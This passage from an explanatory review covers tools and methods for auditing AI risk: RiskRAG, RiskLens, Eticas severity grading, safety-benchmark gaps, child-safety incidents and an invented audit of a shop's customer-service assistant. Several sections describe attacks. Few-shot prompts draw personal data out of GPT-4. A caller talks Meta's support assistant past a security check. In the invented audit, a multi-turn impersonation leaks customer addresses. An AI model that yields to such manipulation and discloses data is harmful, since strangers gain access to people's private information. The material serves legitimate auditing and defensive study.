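3. Another tool, ExploreGen, suggests realistic uses of the model. RiskRAG keeps the four most likely and links each risk to a use.
4. GPT-4o extracts mitigations from similar models' cards and links them to the risks.
5. RiskRAG ranks the risks, giving priority to those that affect more uses or come from a recorded incident.

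RiskRAG can use incidents that an exact join would miss. In one incident, somebody apparently used AI to alter a speaker's conference photograph inappropriately. The incident record did not include a model's name, so RiskRAG linked it to image-editing models such as instruct-pix2pix. This is a sensible way to find risks, but it can mislead readers, because the report on each linked model will mark the risk as having caused real harm and therefore rank it higher, even if nobody knows whether that model was involved.

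Rao and colleagues tested whether the software could retrieve the risks listed on 215 popular model cards from each model's description alone. When it drew on the ten most similar cards, it found 75% of the listed risks, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved were on the card being tested. A much simpler search based on counting words did just as well, with 75% and 21%.

The researchers reply that the cards are incomplete, so a risk missing from a card may still be relevant. They examined the results for the ten most downloaded models and found most of the extra risks relevant. The drafts still need checking, because RiskRAG once listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could only describe images.

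### What people did with RiskRAG's reports

Rao and colleagues compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk sections of the original model cards in two user studies. In the first, 50 AI developers had to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot. Each developer saw a RiskRAG report for one model and the original card's risk sections for another, in random order.

The developers preferred RiskRAG's report in 74% of cases. On a five-point scale, they rated it higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). Ratings for how easy the risks were to understand and how relevant they were to the task did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The study therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that RiskRAG met every design requirement better, since one requirement was relevance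 to a particular use. The researchers suggest adding a tool that generates risks for specific applications.

The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each person chose between two models for describing photographs, and between two others for transcribing speech. They first chose based on short descriptions. They could then change their choice after reading about a related incident, such as an image model labelling a Black couple as "gorillas", and either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of the original cards. Everyone used RiskRAG for one task and the original cards for the other.

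Three of the paper's authors scored the participants' explanations by counting the risks and mitigations they mentioned and rating the quality of the argument. Developers and designers scored significantly higher with RiskRAG, but media professionals did not. Part of the gain may come from the reports' longer list of risks, which gives people more to mention.

RiskRAG was the favourite of 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals. Some who preferred the original cards liked the detailed text or found the format more familiar.

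Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading either document. Their confidence dropped more with RiskRAG, but the difference between the two documents was not statistically significant. The researchers link the larger drop to more cautious reasoning.

The study can't show whether RiskRAG leads people to choose safer models, because the researchers deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks. They also acknowledge that both studies were one-off exercises in an artificial setting.

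### How RiskLens ranks past incidents

RiskRAG starts from a model, but many companies need to know which past failures could happen to their product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

GPT-4o describes every product and incident by the same eight features, such as the type of technology and the field of application. RiskLens then gives each incident a relevance score for the product:

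score = σ(Σ βᵢ × mᵢ + βₜ × s + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for feature i, and 0 if they don't. The weight βᵢ determines how much a match on that feature counts. The similarity of the two descriptions is s, its weight is βₜ, and b is a constant. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose PortraitSpeak and the Toronto fraud match only on technology type and output type, and their descriptions have a similarity of 0.6. The weights below are the published ones, while the matches, the similarity and the constant are invented.

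| Part of the score | Weight | Match or similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | 1 | 1.178 |
| Application domain | 1.058 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 0 | 0 |
| Output type | 0.762 | 1 | 0.762 |
| Target user group | 0.650 | 0 | 0 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | 0 | 0 |
| Text similarity | 0.503 | 0.6 | 0.302 |
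| Constant | | | −3.000 |
| Total | | | −0.758 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^0.758), or 0.32. If the application domain also matched, the total would rise to 0.300 and the score to 0.57. The constant is the same for every incident, so it changes the scores but not the order in which RiskLens lists the incidents.

A score of 0.57 is a prediction of how relevant GPT-4o would rate the incident, not a 57% chance that PortraitSpeak will cause such a fraud. To train the scoring model, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 product-incident pairs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance and how easily somebody could exploit the weakness. They then averaged the six ratings and converted the average to a 0-to-1 scale.

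The weights can penalise useful incidents from other industries. The Toronto fraud loses 1.058 points because it concerned legal services, although a criminal could use a video service to impersonate a doctor just as easily. Tang and colleagues recognise that incidents from other fields can be informative, and RiskLens sometimes finds them. For a digital wallet called Fryda, it recommended an incident at the chatbot company Character AI in which users could see other people's private conversations.

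### How often GPT-4o preferred RiskLens

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a baseline that ranked incidents by text similarity alone. They gave GPT-4o one recommendation from each method, without identifying the methods, and had it choose the one more relevant to the product's risks.

| Test | Comparisons | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight features | 246 | 212 (86.2%) |
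| Products from November 2024 to June 2026 | 150 | 128 (85.3%) |
| After adding 13 features | 245 | 224 (91.4%) |

The first test compared the top five recommendations for each of 50 products outside the training data. The second compared only the top recommendation for each of 150 later products. RiskLens kept its advantage even though the share of autonomous agents among the products had risen from 1% to 18%.

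The 13 added features came from a study of 21 people familiar with AI. They drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. Many of their comments were about whether an incident applied to the product. One participant pointed out that a privacy incident might not be relevant if the company already had its users' informed consent. The added features include existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the country's laws.

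Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. One said their judgement began as "a gut feeling" but the incident descriptions helped them justify it. However, the study had no control group, so the plans might have improved simply because people spent more time on them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that nobody independently rated the plans.

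### Why the percentages are weak evidence

GPT-4o supplied the training ratings and also judged the results. This gave RiskLens a large advantage, because it was trained to predict GPT-4o's relevance ratings and the baseline was not. Tang and colleagues note that the two tasks differed, because GPT-4o rated single pairs for training and compared two recommendations for the test. That makes the test less circular, but both tasks still relied on the same model to assess relevance.

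In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a version on text alone with the same ratings. Its average squared error was about three times that of the full model (0.0569 against 0.0177), which suggests that the features help to predict GPT-4o's ratings. The comparison does not test whether those ratings are right.

The researchers therefore checked GPT-4o's choices on 50 of the comparisons, with one researcher judging them and a second verifying the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, with a kappa of 0.71, which is usually interpreted as substantial agreement. Because they checked only 50 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

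The kappa may also make the agreement look better than it was. A value of 0.71 with 86% agreement implies that the raters would have agreed on about 52% of cases by chance, as expected if they recorded whether the first or second recommendation was better and the order was random. But if both raters had preferred RiskLens about 86% of the time, as GPT-4o did in the full test, they would have agreed on the better method in about 76% of cases by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.4. To settle the question, independent raters would need to judge many more cases where GPT-4o preferred the baseline.

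The rise from 86.2% to 91.4% is not clear evidence that the 13 features helped, because the researchers also changed GPT-4o's judging criteria to include matters such as jurisdiction and affected groups, which the new features describe. Having GPT-4o judge the old and new versions by the same criteria would separate the two effects.

Tang and colleagues call their human check a partial validation and say that broader assessment is necessary. They say they didn't ask a language model to choose from all the incidents because the full collection was too long for the model available when they designed RiskLens. Newer models may be able to process the whole collection, so it would now be useful to compare that approach with RiskLens.

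Nobody has yet shown that RiskRAG or RiskLens prevents harm. The studies measured preferences, explanations and relevance. To measure prevention, researchers would have to follow products after release and compare teams that used the tools with similar teams that didn't.

### Turning a suggestion into a recorded link

An auditor can already use similarity search to find candidates for a linked record. For PortraitSpeak, a search might return the Toronto fraud, a cloned voice in a bank scam and a leak of users' photographs. The auditor would read each source, decide whether the same thing could happen at PortraitSpeak, and record the reason, the incident's number and the date of the search.

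The auditor should record rejected candidates too. Tang and colleagues point out that people can learn about a product's risks from an incident even when a safeguard makes it unlikely to recur in that product. If the auditor dismisses the Toronto fraud because PortraitSpeak asks for proof of consent, the audit depends on that safeguard, so the auditor has to test whether it works.

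## From a listed risk to an audit finding

A linked record gives an auditor a reason to run a test. The auditor still has to design the test, run it and decide how bad the result is. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) say in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that nearly all published risk taxonomies stop before this stage. In the paper, they take one risk, the leakage of personal data, through to a grade. All three work at Eticas, a company that sells AI audits.

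### How Eticas grades a leak of personal data

Eticas separates a risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can come about. Personal data, for example, can leak through disclosure, when somebody enters the data while using a system and the model later reveals them to another party. They can also leak through memorisation, when a model repeats data from its training material. A third mechanism, in which one business customer's data reach another customer, has no test yet. Eticas still lists it so that readers can see the audit doesn't cover it.

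For disclosure, the auditor goes through four steps:

1. Choose probes, which are procedures for provoking the failure. Eticas uses three. The first simply asks for the data. The second starts by showing the model one example of a model disclosing such data, and the third shows it three.
2. Calculate a metric. Here it is the disclosure rate, the share of trials in which the planted email address appears in the model's output.
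3. Convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, using thresholds set in advance.
4. Give the risk a grade from A to E based on the highest severity, and add a label for how widespread the problem is.

The results below are for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Probe | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

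The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. Eticas adds the label "systemic" because at least two of the three results have a severity of 3 or more.

### Why the worst result sets the grade

The mean of the three rates is 45%, which describes none of the three conditions. It hides the fact that the model resisted a plain request and then failed under light pressure, which is the most useful finding for a company that wants to use the model. An auditor could also lower the mean by adding easy probes. Three more plain requests at 0% would lower it to 22.5%, while the peak would stay at 84%.

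The peak has the opposite weakness, because extra probes can raise it but not lower it. An auditor who tries harder attacks tends to give the same product a worse grade. Two companies' grades are therefore comparable only if their auditors used the same probes. A report should give every result beside the grade.

Eticas also calculates the rate separately for each type of personal data. With the same number of trials for each type, a model that leaked 60% of email addresses and nothing from nine other types would have a pooled rate of only 6%.

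The thresholds depend on the mechanism. Severity 5 starts at a rate of 60% for disclosure but 30% for memorisation, so the 51% in the table would have counted as severity 5 if the model had memorised the addresses. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that a user who types in personal data has some awareness of the exposure, whereas nobody using the model knows what it may repeat from its training data. This makes sense for a chatbot that people talk to about themselves, but it is less convincing for a customer-service assistant, because the company supplies the customer's record and the customer may not know that the assistant can read it. An auditor could reasonably apply the stricter 30% threshold there.

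### What the example leaves open

Eticas took the rates from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a published assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates provide no evidence about current models. The example shows that the steps fit together, but not that a product graded E harms more people than one graded C.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the thresholds as a first calibration that they will refine. Small samples can make a threshold hard to apply. If 51% came from 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 61%, so the true rate could fall on either side of the line between severities 4 and 5.

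Eticas has gone all the way from listed risk to audit finding on published data in two areas, privacy and bias. It publishes 32 of its 70 risk subcategories but withholds most of its tests and thresholds, which it treats as its commercial method. An outsider can therefore check the reasoning behind this E grade but not behind most other grades, and a client who receives one of those should ask for the thresholds.

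### What BenchmarkCards record

Eticas took its probes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Other auditors can do the same if they know what a benchmark measures. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard description, much like a model card, that covers a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring method, targeted risks, and ethical and legal issues. The risks come from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, so an auditor who has chosen a risk there can look for a benchmark that targets it.

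The fields for limitations and unsuitable uses are especially helpful. The card for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering, says that it covers only certain kinds of bias and is limited to US English, although other researchers have extended it to a few more languages. The card for RealToxicityPrompts warns that the benchmark relies heavily on software to detect toxic language, and that the software may misclassify some of it.

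Sokol and colleagues matched more than 130 benchmarks to published lists of risks and found many for bias but few for effects on jobs. A benchmark card can help an auditor notice such a gap, but it can't show whether a good score means less harm in use. A language model fills in one of the card's fields on targeted risks, so the auditor should check that field against the benchmark itself.

### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

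*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predefined triggers. In 143, the model answers a single message, so these benchmarks can't detect a failure that develops over a conversation. Only 72 specify the risks they leave out.

The agent benchmark InjecAgent, in which every case involves an attacker, has a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues found that its cases cover only three of the 12 attack surfaces in their incident registry.

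Most benchmarks also reveal little about how severe a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

A failure rate on a benchmark isn't the chance of failure in use either, because people make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

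expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to their data.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
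| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper's results for the last two rows, equivalent to about 1,150 and 120, don't follow from the formula and may be swapped. On the corrected figures, the model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but would still answer about six times as many sexual requests.

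The estimate assumes that ordinary requests are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark. It also does not account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of bad answers about sexual content.

The potential harm from a model also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

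### Where harm to children arises

Incident records offer another way to judge whether tests cover the right things. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children by their main failure:

- 779 (59%) involved the way people deployed, governed or designed the product.
- 297 (22%) involved misuse.
- 196 (15%) involved the model's behaviour or another technical fault.
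- 59 (4%) involved the handling of private data.

An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A test of the detector could have measured how often it makes such mistakes. To foresee the harm, an auditor would also have had to ask what the school does after an alarm and whether a person checks the image before the police respond.

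In another case, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so no safeguard that depended on the victim's own account could have protected them.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models can't by themselves anticipate the harms most often documented for children. The incidents support this, but the researchers ran no benchmarks, so they didn't measure how much the tests miss. Two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers treat the results on failure type as provisional for that reason. The study took 1,143 of its incidents from the OECD's Monitor, which is based on news reports.

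The 15% also doesn't measure what share of incidents testing could have prevented. Snap's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues describe this as mainly a failure to respect the context. An auditor with a test account for a 13-year-old could have found the problem by asking a few questions. The study is therefore a good argument for testing the finished product in the setting where people use it.

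Auditors can also base test questions on incidents. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, had a language model write 65 unsafe requests based on 13 incidents in education. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe messages, each caught only 48% to 51% of them. But 37 of the requests concerned cheating, which a general safety filter may not have been trained to block. The result suggests that a school shouldn't rely on this filter alone, but it provides little evidence about how well the filter detects more dangerous requests.

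### What worst-case scores add

A benchmark with fixed questions can also miss a failure that appears only when somebody rewords the question. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which tests for such failures. It covers four areas that the EU's Code of Practice treats as systemic risks in the legal sense: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

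The study tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. It changed each item's wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. It also placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to finish a task. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

The average score includes all these conditions. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result. All 18 models scored lower on the worst-case score, by 14.8 to 36.6 points. The table shows four of these models.

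| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

The worst-case scores of Gemma and Llama differ by more than 14 points, but an auditor who looked only at the averages would consider the two models equally safe.

Part of the drop from the average score to the worst-case score is arithmetic. If a model has a 90% chance of answering safely each time, and the auditor asks every question in five versions, the average score is 90%. But if the answers are independent, the chance that all five are safe is 59% (0.9⁵). The score falls by 31 percentage points even though no version is harder than another. The worst case is a sensible measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. For a customer who asks once,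 the average is more relevant, provided the test questions resemble the customer's.

Changing a question can also change what it tests. In a check of 96 altered items, a human rater judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The worst-case score uses the lowest result, so one badly altered version can determine an item's score.

The index's website also lets users take a model's general ability into account:

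final score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability, and w is a weight from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets an adjusted score of 80 if w is 0, but about 57 if w is 0.5. The adjustment reflects the fact that greater capability can make misuse more dangerous. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaved should set w to 0, which leaves the safety score unchanged.

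In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the displayed score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say the index isn't a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

### A constructed audit of a customer-service assistant

The following audit is invented, but the past incident and the research it mentions are real. An online shop has fine-tuned an open model on 40,000 old conversations between customers and staff. The resulting assistant answers questions, looks up orders and changes delivery addresses. The shop hires an outside firm to test it for three weeks.

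The auditors start with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. They keep privacy, security, fraud, false information and unequal performance across groups, and record why they excluded each of the others. They then turn the privacy risk into a pass-or-fail criterion: the assistant must not give a customer's personal data to anyone who hasn't passed the shop's identity check. Before testing, they decide that giving a single home address to a stranger is a serious failure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues likewise say that in regulated settings one leak may justify a higher severity rating, however low the leak rate.

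Next, the auditors search for incidents and find the Instagram break-ins through Meta's AI support assistant. They use these to identify a scenario (a caller talks the assistant out of a security check) and an affected group (the account holders who aren't part of the conversation). They then ask which of the shop's customers could suffer most. One possibility is a customer who has moved to escape a violent partner, since the former partner may know their old order numbers and an email address they still use.

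The fine-tuned model has no card of its own, so the auditors look up the base model in a model-level catalogue. The entry includes the developer's warning that the base model performs worse in languages other than English. Many of the shop's customers write in Spanish, so the auditors decide to run every privacy test in both English and Spanish.

The auditors create 100 customer accounts on the live service, each with an invented address that a model couldn't guess, so a leak is easy to recognise. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) looked for leaked training data in conversations with three open models. Only 18% to 28% of the new email-like strings in the models' replies matched the reference set, so an auditor who counted every plausible address as a leak could greatly overstate the problem.

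The auditors try three probes on every account in each language:

| What the caller does | Addresses disclosed in English | Addresses disclosed in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the address without proof of identity | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gives a correct order number | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Claims over several messages to be the customer's partner | 14 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

A test that used only single messages would have found very few of these leaks. On the last probe, the gap between the languages is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 28, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Where no leaks were found, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

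The auditors then trace the leak to the service, which gives the assistant the customer's full record before the identity check and relies on the assistant to keep it secret. Testing the base model or the fine-tuned model alone would have missed the leak, because neither model had seen the invented addresses in training.

The auditors report that release 2.4 of the assistant, tested from 2 to 20 November 2026, gave a customer's address to an unverified caller in up to 14% of English conversations and up to 31% of Spanish ones, depending on the probe. The release fails the criterion. The auditors recommend that the service withhold the record until the caller passes the check. After the repair, they repeat the test with new accounts and wording, so the shop can't pass by blocking only the original questions.

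### How access limits the conclusion

The shop let the auditors use the assistant and read a description of how it works, but refused to show them the 40,000 conversations, so they couldn't properly test whether the model had memorised real customers' data. If it produced an address, they couldn't tell whether the address belonged to a customer or the model had made it up. The auditors have to list memorisation as "not tested" in their report, because "no leak found" would suggest that they had tested for it.

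*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that make such limits explicit. The levels are meant for developers of the most advanced models, but the reasoning also applies to a shop. The third column below applies each level to the invented audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the shop's auditors could examine | What could still escape them |
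|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the system and some internal information | Whether the assistant leaks data under their probes | Failures that take more skill to provoke; false statements by the company |
| 2. Moderate | Months; records, staff interviews, partial access to the model's workings and training data | Whether the model memorised the conversations they sampled; whether customers use the version they tested | Problems in material they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
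| 3. High | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Whether a repaired fault returns after an update | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Whether the shop secretly runs another version without safeguards | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year, and the top two no earlier than 2027. For a leading developer, they very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

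The shop's three-week audit is at the first level. This access is enough to prove the leak, because the auditors have the conversations in which it happened. If they had found nothing, they could have concluded only that their probes found no leak in three weeks. Limited access therefore weakens evidence that a system has no fault much more than it weakens evidence of a fault.

Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. The shop may have a good reason to refuse, since the conversations contain personal data. The auditors could offer to examine the conversations on the shop's own computers and take away only the counts. If the shop refuses that too, the auditors should include the refusal in their report.

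A well-supported finding can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool, a looser filter or a change to the system's instructions can alter its behavior. Auditors should therefore list the settings they tested and the changes that would require a new test. For example, if the shop starts letting the assistant pay refunds in December, auditors cannot use the November results to judge whether a fraudster could talk it into sending money.
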